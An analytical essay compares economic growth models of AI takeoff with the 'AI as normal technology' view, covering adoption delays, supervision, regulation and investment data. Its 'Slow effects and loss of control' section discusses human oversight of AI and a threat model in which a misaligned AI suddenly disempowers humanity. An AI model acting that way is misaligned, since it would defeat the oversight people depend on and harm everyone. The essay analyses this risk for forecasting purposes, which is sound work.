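New tasks may do little to slow growth, though. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), workers' share of income settles at about 40% without new tasks and about 60% when new tasks balance automation. Output is almost the same in both cases because the model assumes that new tasks are as productive as old ones. Scarce human work could still limit output, but in Davidson's formula automating half of all tasks can raise output up to eightfold. An eightfold rise over 20 years is growth of 11% a year (a worked calculation), so there could still be a boom even if people always have half the work to do.

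Requiring human supervision could slow growth more. Let *k* be the number of hours of AI work that one hour of human supervision can cover. If AI is not allowed to work unsupervised and everyone ends up supervising, output can grow only as fast as *k*. Growth would then stay under 5% a year only if *k* took at least 14 years to double.

Software engineering gives some support for a low *k*. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job. The other two parts are deciding what to build and understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it, and Narayanan thinks these may be growing. By that estimate, an engineer would finish only 1.5 times as much (1 ÷ 2/3) even if coding and debugging took no time.

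Narayanan and Kapoor would rather control AI through audits, automatic monitoring, circuit breakers and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones than have people approve every decision. They expect case-by-case approval to turn into rubber-stamping or to lose out to less safe competitors. A company that switches from approving every decision to auditing one in a hundred raises *k* about a hundredfold. The better these methods work, the less supervision slows the economy.

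### Learning from use

Narayanan thinks adoption limits the speed of innovation, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives several reasons why. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' habits and not in any document, so AI may have to learn it on the job. It may have to do so separately in each industry, or even in each firm, because firms and patients don't want to share their data. New medical and social knowledge also requires experiments on people, which society won't let AI companies run at whatever scale they like.

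The modellers acknowledge this omission. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, include "ignores data/environment" in a short list of limitations. Epoch AI says that leaving out data could make GATE's automation dates too early, especially for tasks involving physical experiments.

A simple repair is to let capability run only a certain distance ahead of use:

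- automatable share = the smaller of (what compute allows) and (deployed share + *m*)

If *m* is 20 percentage points, τ is 10 years and compute is plentiful, the deployed share rises by a steady 2 points a year under the simple adoption equation.

| Worked calculation, τ = 10 years | Capability depends on compute alone | Capability also needs practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them | 3 years | 40 years |
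| Time for the deployed share to rise from 20% to 80% | 14 years | 30 years |
| Average growth over the first 20 years | 13% a year | 5.6% a year |

If cognitive tasks are half of all work, growth in the last column falls to about 4.1%, which meets the slow-diffusion target. More chips don't help once practice is the constraint. The drawback is that capability no longer rises fast.

The dispute is over the value of *m*. *Lab vs. Life* mentions that an AI that became superb at coding in the laboratory might pick up general skills that transfer to other work with little feedback, which would make *m* large. Copying also matters, because a company could give every copy of a model what one copy has learned, whereas a human trainee's experience stays with the trainee. The equation should count use anywhere if lessons from one hospital apply in the next. Otherwise, each hospital needs its own deployed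 share, and progress is much slower. Either way, a model can include the claim, and leaving it out changes the forecast a great deal.

### Regulation that responds to errors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to act when AI enters areas where mistakes can do serious harm. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge that led to new curbs on trading. Automated trading probably played a part in the crash. In GATE, the user sets any policy in advance, and nothing in the model tightens it after an accident.

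A modeller could assume that regulators hold the total harm from AI errors constant in a risky field. They would then let AI use double each time the error rate halves, so raising AI's share of the work from 1% to 64% would take six halvings.

Narayanan reports that the reliability of leading AI agents rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose sharply. If reliability started at 80%, errors would halve about every five years with a five-point gain, or every two years with a ten-point gain. The six halvings would then take between 12 and 29 years. The starting point is assumed, and a reliability score isn't a count of harmful errors, but the calculation shows how regulation alone could cause a delay of decades.

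But regulators may follow a different rule. If they approve AI once it makes fewer mistakes than people, AI use could stay low for years and then jump. Self-driving cars suggest that regulation can also redirect a technology without stopping it. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise fell behind Waymo, its more careful rival, in large part because it lost its licence.

It is also unclear how much of this part of the view is a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we can and must regulate" such uses, which is advice. *Lab vs. Life* reduces their view to one prediction, that there is no fast path to AI general enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and one choice, that people won't abandon safety measures. A model can take the choice as an input and show what happens with and without it, but it can't predict which choice governments will make.

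### One number for capability

Narayanan and Kapoor think no single scale can measure intelligence, which is an objection to using effective compute to represent everything AI can do. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan distinguishes four kinds of progress that people often confuse: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others.

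The politician and economist Andrew Leigh makes a similar complaint about growth theory in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He notes that the theory usually treats technology as one number that raises all output, and he argues that models should let productivity vary by task. Davidson's model and GATE partly do this by dividing work into tasks, but a single number still determines which tasks AI can do.

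Epoch AI gives two examples of what effective compute leaves out. First, some new algorithms let AI do tasks it can already do with less compute, while others let it do new tasks, but effective compute treats them alike. Second, the time it takes to move data between chips may severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. At GATE's default settings, with software at its ceiling and the allowance for longer thinking, full automation needs a run of about 10^30 operations (a worked calculation), which is within the range where adding chips may stop helping.

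However, the models need only an order in which tasks come within AI's reach as compute grows, so intelligence doesn't have to be a single quantity. They can represent an AI that proves theorems but can't calm an angry customer by placing theorem proving earlier in the order. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related argument that intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow comparisons, such as between a person and a mouse.

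The order no longer holds if AI needs two abilities that improve at different speeds. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A company can use the first agent for the tasks it handles, but the second is nearly useless for automation. A better model would therefore have separate variables for accuracy and reliability. If AI is accurate enough for 90% of tasks but reliable enough for only 30%, the automatable share is between 20% and 30%, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Extrapolating from accuracy alone would overestimate that share by a factor of at least three. This change only adds variables, and the model can still combine them into a single automatable share.

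Narayanan and Kapoor also say that some tasks have limits that no amount of computing can overcome. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because chance decides much of the outcome and people are already near the limit. This matters less for takeoff than it may seem. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* requires AI to do each task only as well as a human professional, so an AI that ties with the best forecasters can still replace them.

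The limits may also be rarer than Narayanan and Kapoor think. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites protein structure prediction, where the apparent limit came from people and their methods. Those methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

### A list that never ends

Adding new tasks doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that the set of valuable tasks keeps changing, so AI can never automate all of them. Davidson's model avoids this problem by fixing task weights at their 2020 values. Suppose AI takes over 90% of work by that measure, the prices of those tasks fall by 90%, and people buy the same amount of everything. If total spending starts at 100, spending on the automated tasks falls from 90 to 9, while spending on the rest stays at 10. AI then does 90% of the work at 2020 values but only 47% at the new prices. A model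 could report both figures, since both are correct.

The modellers have a good reply to most of this objection. AI that can do nine-tenths of the work people were paid for in 2020 would be an enormous change, whatever new work appears, and a fixed list of tasks is enough to forecast it.

When AI does 100% of tasks, the equations remove every limit that human labour places on output. Forecasting that case isn't enough, because those limits remain if AI can do every task on the 2020 list but people still do a tenth of the work that others value. In Davidson's formula, however, output can still increase up to a thousandfold when people do a tenth of tasks. Changes to the task list therefore affect the distant future far more than the next few decades, unless substitution between tasks is much harder than Davidson assumes.

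Accountability is harder to fit into the models. If the law or a customer requires a person to answer for a decision, better AI can't take over that role, because the requirement concerns who is responsible, not how well the work is done. A modeller can cap automation by reserving a fraction of tasks for people, but legislatures and courts would set that fraction, and more compute would no longer make those tasks automatable.

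### Social effects that nobody can calculate

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's design settles its effects on society. In their guide, they cite recent surprises as evidence. Most observers didn't foresee AI companions, while widely predicted election manipulation hasn't materialised. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Its technical predictions were very accurate, but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

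A modeller could add random shocks to a run, but would first have to say what kinds are possible and how large they are. The objection is that nobody can do this in advance, so adding equations can't fully answer it.

Still, total output can be easier to predict than the events behind it. In AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, the economist Matt Clancy notes that income per person grew by roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century, despite many social surprises. Clancy is much less confident about very fast growth. Ten years at 20% would bring about 90 years' worth of progress, and Clancy isn't sure that growth models can extrapolate that far beyond experience. This doubt applies more to the fast runs than to a run with 4% growth, which stays close to the historical data.

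Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions. GATE reaches a similar result by leaving out courts, unions and hospital boards, so no institution in the model can resist AI adoption.

The objection also applies to the slow-diffusion forecast, since "decades, not years" is itself a prediction about society. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by saying that people's habits tend to change slowly but predictably, while institutional reform is much more uncertain. That distinction is reasonable, but it supports a wide range of adoption delays, including some short ones.

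### Simplification and vagueness

Every model simplifies, so a list of omissions doesn't refute a model. According to Clancy, economists try to choose simplifications that wouldn't much change the result if they were made more realistic. The omissions above differ a lot by this test. New tasks hardly change output in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, but the need for practice stretches a three-year rise in capability to 40 years.

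Epoch AI accepts that varying a model's inputs can't fully make up for structure the model lacks. Davidson thinks some of his broad conclusions hold even for readers who reject the compute-centric framework.

Modellers can fairly complain that parts of the normal-technology view are too vague to test. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find the core of their thesis "almost tautological", and they call it a very weak claim. If a claim fits any speed of adoption, modellers can't use it to choose a parameter value.

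The complaint is less fair to the original essay, which makes risky predictions. Besides the one about elections, it predicts that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. The predictions are at least testable, although neither model has a variable they would change.

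### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, despite having nearly the same biology, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Those who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about this and concentrate on giving powerful AI the right goals.

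Neither model separates what AI can do from what people let it do. In both, AI does a task once it can do so profitably. A modeller could add a permitted share, the fraction of tasks that people let AI carry out without their approval, and keep the deployed share below it. This limit differs from an adoption delay because people might keep it in place forever and would choose it for reasons other than cost.

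Measuring the permitted share would be hard because formal authority can differ from real influence. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such an executive would still formally control the company. A useful measure would record how often people overrule the AI and whether the results improve when they do.

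Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this is true by construction, since any improvement in the AI also improves the team. After losing a chess match to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a machine together would beat the machine alone. By about 2013, according to the same critique, the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the machines' advantage in chess to speed, which they say matters in few other areas. Comparing AI alone with AI plus a person, job by job, would show whether they are right.

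The critique also contains an objection to the distinction itself. The most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they hire clever people, so intelligence still helps them get power. This is a good reason to make power depend partly on capability in a model, but it doesn't show that permission is irrelevant.

### Slow effects and loss of control

Some critics accept the slow timeline but still reject the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But it argues that adoption is slow because of the institutions adopting AI, so the pace is little evidence about the technology itself. A technology that can replace human thought might take 50 years to spread and still differ in kind from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that by "normal" they mean people should treat AI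 as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies divide into normal and abnormal ones. The two sides still disagree about whether people can stay in charge of AI.

The models have no variable for the loss of human control, so they can't settle the disagreement between the AI Futures Project, which fears an AI takeover, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who are confident in human oversight. In GATE, for example, digital workers do whatever the planner assigns them and people consume the proceeds, so full automation always makes people richer.

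Davidson considers control very important but discusses it outside the model. His *Takeoff speeds report* explains that a faster takeoff would leave less time for warning signs and for safety research on nearly dangerous systems, and could concentrate power in fewer hands. It also describes an extreme case in which regulation prevents almost all economic impact until a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, suddenly disempowers humanity. The economic data before the takeover would look like the slow-diffusion forecast.

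A modeller could add a yearly probability of losing control that rises with AI's power and falls with the quality of oversight. Slow diffusion would then be safer than fast diffusion only if the extra time lowered the yearly risk enough. For example, using invented rates, a 1% yearly risk over 30 years gives a total risk of 26%, while a 5% yearly risk over three years gives 14%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably set the yearly risk very low, because they think control requires no scientific breakthrough, and the AI Futures Project would set it much higher. Growth and adoption data provide almost no evidence about which estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

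## Judging what a match or a mismatch shows

A run can meet every slow-diffusion target for reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, or miss them all because of one badly chosen input. Before drawing a conclusion from either result, a user should check whether the inputs are believable and how the output changes when one of them does. The run should also fit events so far, and people who hold the slow-diffusion view should recognise the run as a fair version of it.

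### Many settings for one growth rate

Suppose AI adds 20% to output over 20 years. That raises annual growth by about 0.9 percentage points, from an ordinary 3% to 3.9%, which is within the target range. At least three very different settings produce this result.

| Setting (worked calculations) | AI able to do, year 20 | AI used for, year 20 | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rises 0.83 points a year and firms use it at once | 17% | 17% | 1.2 |
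| AI can do every task after 3 years; use follows an S-curve that starts at 1% and grows 15% a year while use is rare | 100% | 17% | 1.2 |
| AI does half of all tasks, ρ is −3.8 and workers can't move | 50% | 50% | At most 1.2 |

Growth statistics can't distinguish these settings, but evidence about the inputs can. In the first, AI can do only 2.5% of tasks after three years, which is hard to reconcile with its results on paid freelance projects. The second assumes extremely fast progress in AI, but surveys of work hours could show within a few years whether AI use is growing at close to 15% a year. The third requires people to stay for decades in occupations where they are no longer needed. It also implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2, below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose.

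### Inputs that share a cause

Slow runs often need several slow inputs at once, as in Davidson's 27-year scenario. If five independent inputs each have a one-in-ten chance of being that slow, the chance that all five are is one in 100,000. If a single cause determines all five, the chance is one in ten. A user who can name a plausible shared cause therefore has a much better case for a slow run than one who only sets five inputs to slow values.

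Links between inputs can also reverse a result. One of Davidson's main conclusions is that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because a wider FLOP gap lets AI start helping with research sooner. According to the published critique that examined the model's automation thresholds, this holds only if whatever slows takeoff doesn't affect the other inputs.

The critic's counterexample starts from the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. This difficulty widens the gap, but it could change two other inputs as well:

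1. AI may be worse at making up for scarce human work in research, so the critic lowers ρ there from −0.5 to −1.25.
2. If integration is already expensive, customers may only want AI that is cheap to run. Developers then can't compensate for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer, so the critic switches that option off.

With both changes and a gap of 10^7 instead of 10^4, Davidson's playground gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI, although the training requirement is the same. This is a good objection to the general conclusion, though the critic's values are no better established than Davidson's. The objection matters for the slow-diffusion forecast because slow reorganisation would affect several inputs.

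An input can depend on the model's own result. To allow for new kinds of work, Davidson suggests making ρ more negative and counting the new tasks in the AGI training requirement. But the number of new tasks depends on how long the transition lasts, which is what the user wants to find out. The user could guess a length, run the model and repeat until the guess and the result agree. Even then, as the critic points out, nobody has shown that the equations still work once their inputs mean something different.

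### The same path with different causes

The same policy can have very different effects in two runs with identical growth. In the worked example below, both runs follow the S-curve from the table above. In Run A, AGI needs enormous amounts of compute, so capability rises slowly, and firms immediately use whatever AI can do. In Run B, AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in three years, but firms' use of it lags far behind.

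Suppose governments cap training runs after 18 months, which stops all further growth in effective compute. In a separate scenario without the cap, firms start adopting AI twice as fast.

| Deployed share (worked calculation) | Run A: AGI is hard to train | Run B: adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| No change, year 20 | 17% | 17% |
| No change, year 40 | 80% | 80% |
| Cap on training, year 20 | 1.2% | 15% |
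| Cap on training, year 40 | 1.2% | 52% |
| Faster adoption, year 20 | 17% | 80% |

In Run A, the cap ends progress almost immediately. In Run B, the cap hardly matters for 20 years, because AI can already do 60% of tasks but people use it for about 1%. Faster adoption has no effect on Run A because it has no adoption delay to shorten. The two runs would count as the same forecast if judged by their growth rates, but a government trying to speed up or slow down AI's effects would need different policies in each.

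A real cap would probably be less drastic in Run A, because better algorithms would keep raising effective compute. Users can try the cap in Epoch AI's GATE, but they would have to add an adoption equation to try the rest.

The comparison shows which causes a run assumes, but not which ones operate in the world. Finding those requires cases in which one possible cause changed and another didn't. In one small example, use of "thinking" models jumped once GPT-5 selected them automatically, though a single product feature is little evidence about adoption by hospitals or insurers.

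### GATE's planner and actual investors

GATE's clearest mismatch with events is in investment. According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about 24% of world output. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses company reports to put actual capital investment in 2025 at $381 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, plus about $38 billion for xAI and four smaller data-centre companies combined.

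GATE's figure is about 60 times that total. The comparison is rough because the companies' figures include warehouses and offices but leave out research salaries and many foreign firms. Still, no reasonable correction would close the gap. S&P Global (2026) puts the five largest spenders' investment over the past five years at $1.1 trillion and reports that analysts expect another $5.3 trillion by 2030. Together, these sums are about a quarter of what GATE's planner would spend in one year.

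The $25 trillion is a recommendation, and real investors could be making a mistake by investing less. Potlogea and Ho treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But GATE's growth rates come from runs in which the planner invests that much, so they can't be used to forecast growth in a world that invests a sixtieth as much.

The jump in spending comes from the planner's decision, not from the starting value. Epoch AI sets initial spending on compute at about $200 billion a year, close to the $226 billion that the five companies invested in 2024. The research wedge and investor uncertainty together reduce spending only to about 15% of world output, which is still some 40 times actual spending.

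Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main reason for the gap. Their suggestions include investors who expect regulation to slow adoption, high taxes on AI profits or expensive robots, and investors who just assume that life will go on as normal. Slower adoption would delay revenue, and to an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, revenue that arrives 20 years late is worth only 15% as much as revenue today (1/1.1^20 ≈ 0.15). GATE has no input for an adoption delay, so if investors' expectation of one is the main reason for the gap, the fault lies in the model's structure.

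Other parts of the structure could also be at fault, including the planner's certainty about the future. Epoch AI itself calls the planner's immediate spending unrealistic and connects such results to the assumption that software can replace people in every task without robots.

Interest rates would help to test that certainty, but GATE doesn't produce any. Epoch AI acknowledges that prices, wages and interest rates would make the model easier to check. With GATE's default inputs, people who were sure that their consumption would grow by 20% a year would want a return of about 34% a year before they postponed any of it (a worked calculation). No major bond market offers a return close to that. Low interest rates are weaker evidence against a boom that people consider possible but uncertain. In Wachter and Wachter's model of such a boom, the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half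 a percentage point.

Their model infers what companies expect from how much they invest. Managers and analysts forecast that the five companies' spending will roughly double to $755 billion in 2026, and the companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this implies between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth in total by 2030, or between 1.2 and 12 points a year over four years. The slow-diffusion forecast is compatible with the low end of that range but not the high end. The method assumes that companies invest sensibly, so it measures what they believe and could be badly wrong about what will happen.

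Davidson's model errs in the opposite direction, with spending growing too slowly. Even after investors "wake up", worldwide spending on computing in the model doubles only about every three years, while the five companies' investment rose by 69% in 2025. This looks like a problem with an input, because a user can enter faster growth in spending without changing any equation. GATE's error is harder to fix by changing inputs. A user could search its input ranges for a run in which AI investment in 2025 is about 0.4% of world output, but a match that depended on AI never doing more than a few tasks would get investment right for the wrong reason.

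Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, which follow from the model's assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's own predictions. It also advises readers to interpret them qualitatively. This is a fair defence of Epoch AI if a forecast fails, but the failure would still mean that at least one of the assumptions behind the forecast is false.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, almost eight times the recent average of about 3%. Wachter and Wachter cite growth of 2.2% in the United States in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and about a fifth of that came from AI investment. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reported a consensus forecast of 2.2% for 2026 as well. It adds that data centres may displace other investment by competing for land and credit, so AI's net contribution could be smaller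 than its share of spending suggests.

Modest growth so far is weaker evidence against GATE than the investment gap. In Epoch AI's account, the planner first moves resources from ordinary capital into chips, which produce little at the beginning, so an economy in the early years of a GATE run could grow slowly. But a large share of its output would be going into AI, and that hasn't happened.

The same data fit the slow-diffusion forecast, though they don't support it strongly. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) conclude that the United States is in a build-out phase, with investment booming and AI use still shallow. Productivity appears to be growing faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but trends in more and less exposed industries have been fairly steady over time. Soto and colleagues add that this wouldn't rule out large gains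 later.

A fast takeoff that begins in 2028 would also look like this in 2026. The note lists changes that would be more informative, such as a widening productivity gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI, or a lasting change in the job market for exposed workers.

### What both camps say about strong AGI

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published afterward, explains that both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years and to spread gradually until "strong AGI" arrives. Success on benchmarks and slow adoption in 2026 therefore give little reason to favor either side.

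They use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, AI will not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in that case their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They think their framework might still help if strong AGI came more gradually.

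*AI 2027* judged strong AGI more likely than not within ten years, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They regard it as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so developing it would require feedback from real use.

This creates a problem for the S-curve run that met all the slow-diffusion targets. In that run, AI can do every cognitive task after three years, but hardly anyone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say that such an AI couldn't exist yet. They might accept a run in which AI quickly becomes able to do, say, 60% of tasks and then improves only as people use it. Growth over the first 20 years could be almost the same in both runs, so checking the targets alone would not reveal the problem.

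In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI affects society, and that the particular effects they expect are secondary. By that standard, Run A above would misrepresent their thesis even if every date and growth rate were right. They also think detailed scenarios for a year such as 2045 make sense only within the rival worldview, so they may object to the exercise itself.

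Approval from people who hold the slow-diffusion view can't be the only test of how it was translated into a model, because they can reject any translation that produces an unwelcome result. It would be fairer to ask them before the run which results would count against their view. The joint article gives one such result, strong AGI in wide use by 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. This could be because the camps disagree about structure, but a small difference in an input can have the same effect. Two people could accept the same equation for software progress and still expect completely different futures if one put the return to research just above the threshold and the other just below it.

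Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, usefully divides each main claim of the superintelligence camp into a direction and a view about speed and scale. The two camps partly agree about the direction of automation, since the joint article says Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. Much of their dispute about automation is about speed, which a model's inputs can often represent. They don't agree that AI is heading towards superintelligence, and no adoption delay can represent that disagreement.

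### When a model can't reproduce the forecast

GATE's inability to reproduce slow diffusion doesn't prove a difference in worldview, since GATE can't represent Greenblatt's much faster forecast either.

RAND's model makes a different distinction, between a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where it can replace them entirely. Annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World. A user who expects people to stay in charge can at least choose the Tool World, an option that neither GATE nor Davidson's model offers. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), so no single model can be treated as representative.

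A run may fail for reasons that are easy to fix, such as the solver settling on a poor plan or the allowed range for an input being too narrow. If neither explains the failure, the modeller can add the simplest equation that expresses the missing claim and show it to both sides. Davidson, who already expects use to lag, would probably accept an adoption delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor might accept only the version in which capability also depends on practice. If *AI 2027* used that equation too but assumed that AI needs very little practice, the two sides would disagree about how much practice AI needs rather than about the equation itself.
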